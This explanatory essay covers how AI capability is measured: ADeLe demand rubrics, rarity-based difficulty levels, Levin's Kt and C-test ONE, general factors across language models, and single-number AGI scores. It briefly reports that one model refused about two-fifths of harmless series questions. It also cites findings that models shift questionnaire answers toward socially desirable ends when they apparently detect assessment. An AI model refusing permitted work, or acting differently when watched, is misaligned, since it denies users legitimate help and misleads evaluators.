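Scales that depend on AI results have to be revised as AI improves. METR has to find longer tasks, and Epoch AI's index estimates how hard a benchmark is from the scores of the systems it rates. Two research projects, both involving Hernández-Orallo, try to define a task's difficulty independently of how current models perform on it. One measures difficulty by how few of the world's people would succeed at the task, and the other by how long a blind search for the answer would take.

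### Rating what a task demands

Item response theory needs a set of test-takers before it can say how hard a question is. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that language models offer a way round this, because they can cheaply read a question and rate it against written rules. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did this with a system called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). It has 18 rubrics:

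- 11 for abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds
- 5 for knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday customs
- 2 for other sources of difficulty: atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared before) and volume (how long a competent person would need to get through it).

Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. This puzzle may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Volume has its own rubric because getting all of ten easy sums right is harder than getting one right, but needs no better arithmetic.

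Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on 16,108 rated questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale from how its success rate fell as the demand rose. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. They report that these profiles predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than the alternatives they tried.

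They also say that the scales do not saturate. That is true in principle, but the current rubrics put everything above level 5 in the same top class.

### Levels as shares of the world population

The rubrics put questions in order, but they don't show that level 3 in one ability is as demanding as level 3 in another. Romero and colleagues try to make the levels comparable by tying them to people. If a share p of the world population would answer a question correctly, its level is

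L = −log_B(p),

where the base B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. ADeLe originally assumed a base of 10.

| Share who would succeed | Level (B = 10) | People among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 8 billion |
| 50% | 0.3 | 4 billion |
| 10% | 1 | 800 million |
| 1% | 2 | 80 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 9 | 8 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10 | fewer than 1 |

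Near level 10, p becomes too small to correspond to any group of living people, though the formula still accepts smaller values. In practice the scale reaches its limit much sooner, because the "5+" class includes both problems that 80,000 people could solve and problems that nobody can.

### Guessing how everyone would do

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to extrapolate from five sources of human results: PISA (15-year-olds in 57 countries), TIMSS (pupils of about 9 to 14), ICAR (an online reasoning test taken mostly by students), UK Biobank (Britons aged 40 to 69) and ReliabilityBench (189 residents of Britain and the United States). In one case, the model received a PISA question about walking speed, a description of the pupils and their success rate of 19 per cent. It had to estimate the success rate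 for a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health.

To check the method, they gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as men or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate in the full sample, which was known. The table compares the models' average errors with the error from making no adjustment.

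| Test | Average error of the five models | Error if one assumes the subgroup is typical |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points | 6.8 |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 | not reported |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 | 12.9 |

The models clearly helped on ICAR. On TIMSS, three of the five did worse than no adjustment, and all five ranked the questions less accurately than the subgroup's own results did. (The comparison is rough, because the two columns average over different sets of cases.)

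The main step, going from schoolchildren to all living adults and infants, would remain untested even if this check gave good results. It is much harder than going from the Britons in a sample to the whole sample, and there is no right answer to compare its results with. The models' estimates also differ. On the TIMSS questions, the world estimates from DeepSeek V3.1 differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, and those from the other four models by 43 to 45. If the adjustments were downwards, a question that 60 per cent of pupils answered correctly would have a world rate of about 51 per cent (level 0.3) by DeepSeek V3.1's estimate and about 16 per cent (level 0.8) by the others'.

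The correlation between predicted and actual results on TIMSS was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, and 0.02 for a group that included Egypt, Indonesia, South Korea and Singapore. Romero and colleagues see this as a useful measure of cultural distance. But the people missing from the test samples are disproportionately those for whom the guesses are worst, so I would not treat the guesses as a substitute for testing those people. Even a few dozen questions given to proper samples in several poorer countries would be a better check than more language models.

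### How much harder each level is

Romero and colleagues used the world estimates to find a base for each kind of demand. They grouped the questions by their most demanding feature, plotted average estimated difficulty against rubric level, and read the base from the slope of the line. The third column below applies each base to level 3, on the assumption that everyone succeeds at level 0.

| Demand | Fitted base | Successful people at level 3 | Fit of the line (R², at most 1) |
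|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 0.65 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 5,100 | 0.86 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 1 in 300 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 | 0.77 |
| Forming new concepts | 3.2 | 1 in 32 | 0.98 |
| Atypicality | 3.0 | 1 in 27 | 0.12 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 5 | 0.57 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 4 | 0.43 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2 | 0.67 |

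If these bases are even roughly right, uncorrected ADeLe levels can't be compared across abilities. An AI system at level 3 in both volume and comprehension would be extraordinary in one and ordinary in the other.

The estimated bases are unreliable. The slope for understanding other minds was negative, so questions at higher levels seemed easier, probably because there were too few hard ones. Extending the line for spatial reasoning down to level 0 implies that only a few per cent of people could do a task that needs no spatial reasoning. Guessing may also have flattened some of the slopes. On a question with four options, a quarter of people who don't know the answer will guess it, so even the hardest such question can't have a level above 0.6 in base 10.

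### Is rarity a ratio measure of difficulty?

Romero and colleagues describe their levels as a ratio scale in Stevens's sense. This has some basis, since level 0 means that everyone succeeds, and a change of base multiplies every level by the same number. Levels can also be added in one case, when a task requires two unrelated skills. If one person in ten can juggle and one in ten can read music, then one in a hundred can do both, so two skills at level 1 combine to make level 2.

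However, the true zero is a property of rarity, and difficulty is not necessarily proportional to rarity. Suppose the task is reaching a shelf instead of answering a question, and the heights people can reach are normally distributed with a mean of 210 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. One person in 100 can reach a shelf at 233 cm, and one in 10,000 can reach a shelf at 247 cm. The levels are 2 and 4, but the second shelf is only 6 per cent higher.

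The scale's zero point also depends on which population we count. Suppose only a quarter of people can read the language of a test. If we leave out the rest, every share becomes four times as large and every level falls by 0.6. Two questions at levels 4 and 2 move to 3.4 and 1.4, so the first question's level goes from twice the second's to about 2.4 times.

A third problem is that an AI system's level can understate its rank among people. If a different 1 per cent of people can answer each of 100 trivia questions, then every question is at level 2 and nobody can answer more than one. A system that answers all 100 has shown level 2, which suggests a rank in the top 1 per cent, but it has outscored everyone by 99 questions. Rarity on single questions therefore has to be supplemented with individual people's scores on whole tests.

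"Level 4" meaningfully describes how many people would succeed at a task if someone has measured or credibly estimated that share. Calling one task "twice as difficult" as another requires an argument beyond the formula.

### Levin's Kt

The other project leaves people out of the definition. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin studied problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to find, and the measure now called Kt comes from his work. For a series of letters it works like this:

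1. Take the series a, d, g, j, m. Suppose that in some simple programming language the shortest program for "move on three letters each time" is 12 bits long and runs for 8 steps.
2. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible programs of 12 bits. Running each of them for 8 steps takes 32,768 steps, or 2¹⁵.
3. The logarithm of this number is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time: 12 + log₂ 8 = 15 bits.

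Kt is the smallest such sum among all programs that produce the series. A 10-bit program that needed 1,024 steps would total 20 bits, so the slightly longer, faster program determines Kt. A program that merely listed 20 unrelated letters would need about 4.7 bits per letter, or 94 bits before counting its running time. Each extra bit of Kt doubles the effort of the blind search.

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used related ideas in the C-test, in which test-takers had to give the next letter in series generated by short programs. They accepted a series only if no other rule of similar length gave a different continuation. The series a, b, b, c, c fails this condition because the next letter is c if the rule is "the nth letter n times" and d if the rule is "one a, then each later letter twice".

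Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of universal intelligence in 2007. It adds up how well an agent does in every environment a computer could simulate, giving the most weight to environments with short descriptions. Nobody can compute this sum exactly, so it is more useful as a definition than as a test.

### A language model as the reference machine

Program length depends on the programming language. On the minimal computer used in the original C-test, a program would have to spell out the days of the week letter by letter, so a series that any child can continue would look complicated. Hernández-Orallo's new version, C-test ONE, replaces that computer with a language model and the programs with English phrases. A phrase's length in bits increases as the probability the model assigns to it falls, so a phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a length of 10 bits. Running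 time is the number of tokens the model generates to reach its answer.

One of his examples takes terms in turn from three repeating lists: restaurant ratings of one to three stars, basic tastes and the days of the week. It begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The 13 terms shown to the models include only four tastes: sweet, sour, salty and bitter.

Without a hint, the reference machine, a small open model called Qwen3-14B, wrongly returned to "sweet" after the four tastes it had seen. The hint "basic tastes" didn't help, but "5 basic tastes" did, because it implied a fifth taste, umami. That hint counts for 31.6 bits, and the 1,184 tokens the model then used add 10.2. The question's Kt is therefore at most 41.8 bits, since a hint with fewer bits might also work.

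This arrangement lets a weak model, Qwen3-14B, set questions for stronger models, because it only has to apply a rule from a description, not discover it. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 series. Of these, 107 gave consistent results, 71 had no other rule of similar cost, and Qwen3-14B could continue 51 when given a description that did not simply list the answer.

### What the twelve models did

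Hernández-Orallo gave the series to twelve language models, which had to get all of the next five terms correct. The rank correlation between a question's Kt and the models' success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that success always fell as Kt rose. He defined a model's ability as the Kt at which its fitted success rate is 50 per cent. For the ten models that also appear in Epoch AI's index, the rank correlation between this ability and the index score was +0.76.

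Most of the predictive power comes from the length of the description. Leaving out running time changes the first correlation only to −0.78. Simply counting the characters in the rule as Gemini first wrote it gives −0.68, which is nearly as good on these series. That count did much worse with one of the other reference machines.

The most ambitious claim is that the test could measure future systems. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, the fitted success rate falls below one-third at 190 bits, and the hardest question is at 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between them a "supraintelligence window". But it contains only ten questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them (20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 56 per cent) in most of its attempts. The newer GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the twelve.

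Refusals make some of the other scores harder to interpret. The series may have triggered safety filters by resembling attempts to trick the model. Claude Fable 5.1 refused in roughly two-fifths of its replies, and another model answered in its place.

### How far the reference machine matters

Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other small models as reference machines. The table gives approximate abilities in bits. Each is the midpoint between the points where the fitted curve crosses two-thirds and one-third.

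| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 239 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 143 | 205 | 142 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 102 | 148 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 121 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol ÷ Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Correlation between Kt and success | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.72 |
| Hardest question | 380 | 190 | 187 |

Abilities measured in bits are about 1.46 times as large under Qwen3-8B as under Qwen3-14B, but the ratios between models change much less. A ratio scale whose unit depends on the machine should behave this way, just as a length in feet is always 3.28 times the length in metres. This is better evidence for a ratio scale than is available for most mental tests, though it comes from three small machines, two from the same family.

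The window is much less robust. With Phi-4-reasoning it shrinks to 9 bits, and with Qwen3-8B it disappears, because the hardest question Qwen3-8B could certify is easier than those where GPT-5.6 Sol starts to fail. The measured difficulty of a single question can also change a lot. The series with the five tastes rises from 42 bits to 75 under Qwen3-8B, and Phi-4-reasoning could not certify it.

### What a bit is worth

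GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is 73 bits above Claude Haiku 4.5's when Qwen3-14B is the reference machine, which makes it 1.8 times as high. Each bit doubles the search, so a blind search would take about 10²² times as long on questions at GPT-5.6 Sol's level as on questions at Claude Haiku 4.5's. Both ratios follow from the same results and use a scale with a true zero, but an employer could not learn from either how much more work the better model could do.

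Neither model searches blindly, however. A system that recognises a pattern, or has learned that umami is a taste, skips nearly all the search that the bits count. Kt therefore describes the question, and a model's ability in bits describes which questions it can answer, not how much searching it does. For bits to be useful in practice, someone would have to show that a gain of, say, 20 bits predicts how much a model improves at other work, such as repairing software. The correlation with Epoch AI's index is early evidence, but it rests on ten models, and all the questions are series in English that draw mainly on Western culture.

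No people took C-test ONE, so it has no human level. A question above GPT-5.6 Sol's range may still be within a person's. For example, the five-taste series might be easy for a cook. Hernández-Orallo could place people on the scale by giving a well-described group the same series and fitting the same curve. With a large enough sample, he could also work out what share of people succeed at each number of bits. One set of questions would then measure both the rarity that Romero and colleagues had to estimate and the search effort that Kt describes.

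## Whether one scale can hold uneven abilities

A score in bits, an IQ and a capabilities index each reduce a test-taker to one number. For people, one number is informative because their mental abilities tend to be correlated. Suppose two abilities follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. Someone two SDs above the mean on the first will on average be one SD above the mean on the second, and has an 88 per cent chance of being better than average at it. If the abilities were unrelated, that chance would be 50 per cent. Machines' abilities may not be correlated in the same way.

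### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that the correlations between mental tests come from a single underlying variable, g, for general intelligence. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between a wide range of tests at 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor is roughly the weighted sum of test scores that best captures the differences between people, and the paper reports that it usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

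If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the best weighted sum captures (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. For ten tests, that is about 50 per cent when r is 0.45 and 10 per cent when the tests are uncorrelated.

A general factor need not come from a general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how psychometric g could exist without psychological g. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated small skills and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 25 skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.5.

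An employer can use the score under either account, because g predicts job performance, education and health whatever its cause. But if Thomson was right, the correlations between tests depend on which small skills the tests share in people, and a machine may use other skills to solve the same tests.

### A general factor among AI models

Researchers have looked for a general factor among AI models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 language models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models, and Krakauer had complete results for 19.

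| Sample | Test-takers | Tests | Variance captured by the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (typical range) | many studies | varied | 40–50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 models | 5 | 77% |

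AI models appear to have a stronger general factor than people, but part of the difference comes from the tests. Many benchmarks have hundreds of questions, which reduces random error and raises correlations. Among Ilić and Gignac's six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. Their collection was also narrow, with no spatial tests. The verbal parts of Wechsler's intelligence scales are similarly narrow, and have correlations of 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

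Another part of the correlation comes from mixing old and new models. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a trend line to each benchmark and compared how far each model was above or below the line for its release date. The general factor still captured 77 per cent of the variance, so improvement over time doesn't fully explain the correlation.

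Krakauer also suggests that the factor weakened when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among the latest models. But the latest group contained only four models. With so few models and benchmarks, even unrelated scores would often give a share above half, and Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm the change.

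The larger problem is that none of these correlations includes people. Suppose four models score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a knowledge quiz and 2, 4, 6 and 8 on visual puzzles, while adults average 35 on the quiz and 60 on the puzzles. One factor explains all the variance among the models, yet every model is above the adult average on the quiz and far below it on the puzzles. A general factor among AI models justifies ranking them against each other on one scale, as Epoch AI's index does, but not putting people on that scale.

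### Equal totals, opposite mistakes

Suppose a test has five questions about which object in a picture is behind another, and five about organic chemistry. Nadia answers all the picture questions correctly and none of the chemistry questions. An AI system does the reverse. Both score 5 out of 10, and an item response model with equal slopes would estimate the same ability for both.

For people, the picture questions are easy and the chemistry questions are hard. If their difficulties are −2 and 2 on the model's scale, a person of ability 0 has an 88 per cent chance of getting each easy question right and a 12 per cent chance on each hard one. The probability that such a person would give Nadia's exact answers is 28 per cent, compared with one in 1.7 billion for the AI system's answers. The AI system's total score is ordinary, but the difficulties estimated from people plainly don't apply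 to it.

Psychometricians say a question shows differential item functioning when members of two groups with the same ability have different chances of answering it correctly. A lower average score in one group isn't enough to establish this, because that group may have less of the ability.

Measurement invariance is the corresponding condition for a whole test. In a simple model, a person's result on part i of the test is

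result = τᵢ + λᵢ × ability + error,

where τᵢ is the result expected at an ability of zero and λᵢ is the gain for each extra unit of ability. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (2025) explains two forms of the condition. Metric invariance requires only that both groups have the same λᵢ. Strong invariance requires the same τᵢ as well, and researchers can reject it if estimates from human answers and from AI answers differ by more than chance allows.

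Metric invariance is enough to compare improvements within each group, but saying that a model is above or below people requires strong invariance. For example, if one of two thermometers always reads three degrees too high, both still correctly measure how much warmer the afternoon is than the morning. But if they are in different rooms, comparing their readings may not show which room is warmer.

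### Do human tests measure the same thing in language models?

Most of the direct evidence concerns personality and attitudes, not ability, and it is mostly negative. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews several failures on questionnaires written for people:

- Models often agreed both with a statement and with its opposite, which shifted some scores by up to 1.5 points.
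- Their answers did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people, although each scale looked consistent by the usual check.
- Their answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 SDs as they saw more questions, apparently because they detected that they were being assessed. More capable models did this more.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compares 56 models with large human samples on questionnaires and behavioural tasks about personality and risk. It concludes that the models' apparent profiles come from the instruments. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) is slightly more positive about tests of sexism, racism and morality. The 17 models it studied gave moderately stable results when the wording changed,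 but stable results can still be wrong, and the paper advises against using such tests without adaptation.

These findings don't settle the matter for tests of ability, where test-takers can't simply agree with everything, but there are signs of problems there too. Ilić and Gignac expected their benchmarks to fall into four groups taken from research on people: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and mathematics. That model gave impossible results (negative variances), and the best alternative had a general factor and one smaller group that merged knowledge and reading. The benchmarks were not designed to separate these abilities, so this is weaker evidence of a problem than the same failure on an intelligence test would be.

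Comparing question difficulty is a more direct check. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to calibrate exams with language models in place of human candidates. On 1,031 questions from a national test in Brazil, ten models consistently underestimated how hard the questions were for people. In another case, the typical error in estimated difficulty was 1.90, though the questions' difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. If the true difficulties were evenly spread, assigning 0 to every question would have given a typical error of about 1.15.

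Invariance can fail between languages even when all the test-takers are models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated questions with their English originals. It found that 48 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems differed significantly in difficulty between the two versions, as did 32 per cent of MMLU questions. The average shift for the mathematics problems was 1.14 units, enough to change a 50 per cent chance of success to 76 or 24 per cent. The translated problems required the same arithmetic, so a low score in Swahili may reflect the model's command of Swahili more than its ability at arithmetic.

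### The case against a single scale

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that better tests would not solve the problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject what they call the linear model, on which one can rank all intelligent beings from less to more intelligent. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
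2. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well in some and badly in others.
3. Nobody can classify and weight them all without making arbitrary choices.
4. Where abilities have weak correlations, reducing them to one number discards a great deal of information.
5. AI systems differ from people in architecture, training and goals, so they will probably combine strengths and weaknesses in unfamiliar ways. This is what makes their intelligence "strange".
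6. Therefore no single scale can rank people and AI systems without being arbitrary.

The first premise is a definition, and someone who identifies intelligence with g could reject it. The second is hard to dispute. People cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is anthropocentric to leave such tasks out just because people are bad at them.

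The third premise, which is the core of the argument, is true: one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give a very different number. How much this matters depends on the fourth premise. Suppose one index weights two abilities 80 to 20 and another weights them 20 to 80. If the abilities are unrelated, the indices have a correlation of only 0.47. If the abilities have a correlation of 0.73, as in Ilić and Gignac's models, the indices have a correlation of 0.89 and will usually rank two models the same way. When one system is at least as good as another at everything, the weights don't affect which ranks higher.

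Chilson and Schwitzgebel, following the psychologist Howard Gardner, describe the correlations between human abilities as poor. That is hard to reconcile with an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50. The fifth premise is better supported, since the evidence on question difficulty shows that different things are hard for models than for people.

The best reply to the whole argument is that a scale can predict well without being complete. A consumer price index also depends on chosen weights, and no household buys exactly the basket it tracks, yet it is a fair guide to what most households will pay. Human g leaves more than half the variance in test scores unexplained and still predicts success at work. But a scale's ability to predict has to be shown separately for each group. A capability index may predict how one language model will compare with another on a new benchmark but predict very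 little about how either will compare with a person.

By the same argument, a single bizarre error does not show that an AI system lacks broad abilities, just as optical illusions do not show that people are unintelligent.

### Ten abilities and one AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proposes a single score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities, worth 10 points each, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard classification in research on human intelligence.

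| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only these two scores. The 57 per cent therefore describes a model released in August 2025, not the current state of AI.

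GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is the share of points it earned on a checklist. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 beats 57 per cent of adults or is 57 per cent as intelligent as one. Each ability is capped at 10 points, so the total doesn't show superhuman performance. A system that did mathematics far better than any adult would still get only 10 points for it. Burnell and colleagues complain that efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance.

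*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the clear choice of comparison group but points out that the definition leaves unclear whether performance that depends on prompting should count.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to give priority to breadth. One can object that hearing then counts as much as reasoning, although many jobs need little hearing. But the choice of weights matters less than the decision to average the abilities at all, and moderate changes to the weights make a modest difference. Leaving out vision, hearing and speed would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 63 per cent, and doubling the weight of memory storage would lower it to 52. GPT-5 also scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could reverse their order.

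### Averages and weakest abilities

Suppose a job uses two abilities that follow bell curves among people. System A is at the 99.99th percentile on one and the 16th on the other. System B is at the 84th on both.

| | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles | 99.99 and 16 | 84 and 84 | |
| Average percentile | 58 | 84 | B |
| SDs from the mean | 3.7 and −1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | |
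| Average in SDs | 1.4 | 1.0 | A |
| Weaker ability | 16th percentile | 84th percentile | B |

The averages disagree because moving from the 84th percentile to the 99.99th adds only 16 points but 2.7 SDs. System A's lead in SDs also depends on distinguishing the 99.99th percentile from the 99th, which would require testing thousands of people. At the 99th, A's average would be 0.7 SDs and B would lead.

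People who test humans rarely face such a stark choice. If the two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, only about one in 2,000 people at the 99.99th percentile on the first would score at or below the 16th percentile on the second. Such uneven profiles are common among AI systems, so the rule for combining scores can determine how they rank.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the AGI score because an average lets strengths make up for severe weaknesses. He considers a family of alternatives, including the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A zero on any score makes the geometric mean zero, and GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent.

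The geometric mean depends heavily on the floor used in place of zero scores. With a floor of 1 per cent, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 per cent. Raising its memory storage score from 0 to 30 per cent would then add only 3 points to the ordinary average but would lift the geometric mean to about 54 per cent. Fourati's preferred measure combines a range of averaging methods, from the ordinary average to one that penalises low scores more than the geometric mean does. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent. Fourati notes that GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 is closer to 24 than to the ordinary average, but agreement with one benchmark is weak support for a measure of general ability.

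The strictest rule counts only the weakest ability. Fourati considers it impractical because the score changes only when that ability improves. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, despite the gains between them. The score also depends on how many abilities are listed. If ten abilities were unrelated, a typical person's weakest would be at about the 9th percentile, so a machine whose weakest was at the 30th would be unusually well balanced.

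The suitable rule depends on how the work combines the abilities. Jo and Wilson describe one model in which a question requires every listed skill and another in which any one of them is enough. Jobs also differ in whether they require every skill or just one.

| Purpose | Useful summary | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Outperform a random person on a randomly chosen one of the two tasks | average percentile | B |
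| Produce the most in total, if results add up and an SD is worth the same on both tasks | average in SDs | A |
| Do work that needs both abilities at every step | weaker ability | B |
| Give each task to whichever system does it better | separate scores | A for one, B for the other |

A delivery robot that plans routes well but often fails to notice pedestrians is unusable, so its buyer should look at the weaker ability. A publisher who needs both translations and cover designs can buy them from different systems and doesn't need a combined score. Burnell and colleagues keep their ten percentiles separate, and expect a significant weakness in any one faculty to prevent a system from doing some tasks that most people can do. Separate scores let buyers check the abilities a job needs, and someone buying a translation system can ignore its inability to recognise a melody.

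## Whether the human range is narrow or wide

One of the best-known arguments about the speed of AI progress places mice, people and machines on a single line of ability, although their uneven abilities make such a line hard to defend. The argument concerns how much of the line people occupy. If the least and most able people are close together, a steadily improving AI system will pass from one to the other very quickly. If they are far apart, AI systems will be roughly comparable to people for years, and employers and governments will have time to learn from them.

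### From the village idiot to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the human range is narrow in *My Childhood Role Model* (May 2008, republished by Read the Sequences). He says intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein because we deal only with other people. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein bunched near the left end and plenty of room on the right. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

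The argument that grew out of this drawing has three steps:

1. Human brains are nearly identical. Einstein and the village idiot have the same parts, with at most minor genetic differences.
2. Such small differences in design mean a small distance in capability.
3. AI developers will cover a small distance quickly.

The essay states the first step outright and supports the second with the remark that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot. It gives no speed for AI progress. Yudkowsky gave one in his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, predicting that AI would at some point leap in capability within weeks or hours, not years or decades. The blogger Scott Alexander spells out the inference in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, writing that for all we know, AI could reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's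 on 2 January.

### Three kinds of distance

The line in the drawing has no unit. One reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog that first published the essay, asked whether Einstein was 20 per cent, 3 times or 10 times smarter than they were, and pointed out that each answer is correct on some scale.

Another reader, Anna Salamon, distinguished two things the line could measure: the effort needed to design a mind, and what that mind can accomplish. She thought people were obviously close together on the first scale, since the differences between chimpanzees and people took far longer to evolve than those among people. She was less sure about the second, especially if one compares differences instead of ratios. Suppose a chimpanzee can solve 1 problem on some list, the village idiot 100 and Einstein 10,000. Each solves 100 times as many as the one before, so the gaps are equal on a logarithmic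 scale. But the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is 9,900 problems, 100 times the difference between the idiot and the chimpanzee.

The three-step argument goes from a difference in brain design to a difference in performance, and then to the effort needed to build a machine. It holds only if all three are small.

Yudkowsky called Salamon's distinction a fair point but doubted that her two scales would diverge much. He added that anyone can make Einstein look far from everyone else by choosing a biased scale, such as the number of times a person has invented general relativity. This is a good reply to the common argument that the human range is wide because most people could never solve a famous open problem in mathematics. A test of the best human achievements gives nearly everyone a zero, however similar people are. If every adult's best high jump were between 2.40 and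 2.45 metres, a bar at 2.45 would still separate the champion from everyone else.

His preferred viewpoint is also biased. If a chimpanzee can't tell two people apart, that may be due more to the chimpanzee's limits than to the people being similar. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can't tell a club player from the world champion by watching them move the pieces, though the champion would win almost every game.

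### How similar human brains are

The essay's examples of shared parts are the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. As one reader pointed out, mice have all three too, so sharing them can't show that two minds are close.

Alexander compared brain sizes instead. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees' brains range from 275 to 500. The largest and smallest human brains differ by 450 cubic centimetres, not much less than the 550 between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain. He calls size a very weak proxy for intelligence, which seems right.

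A more refined proxy, the encephalisation quotient, relates brain size to body size. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and people when measured as a ratio (5 against 3), but smaller when measured as a difference (2 units against 5). Alexander doesn't know which comparison to use, and the measure itself provides no basis for choosing.

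The evolutionary evidence still makes the first step of the argument plausible, but the second step is much weaker. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of AI progress, notes that runners' bodies also have nearly identical designs, yet the worst runners are far slower than the best.

### Breaking a machine and building one

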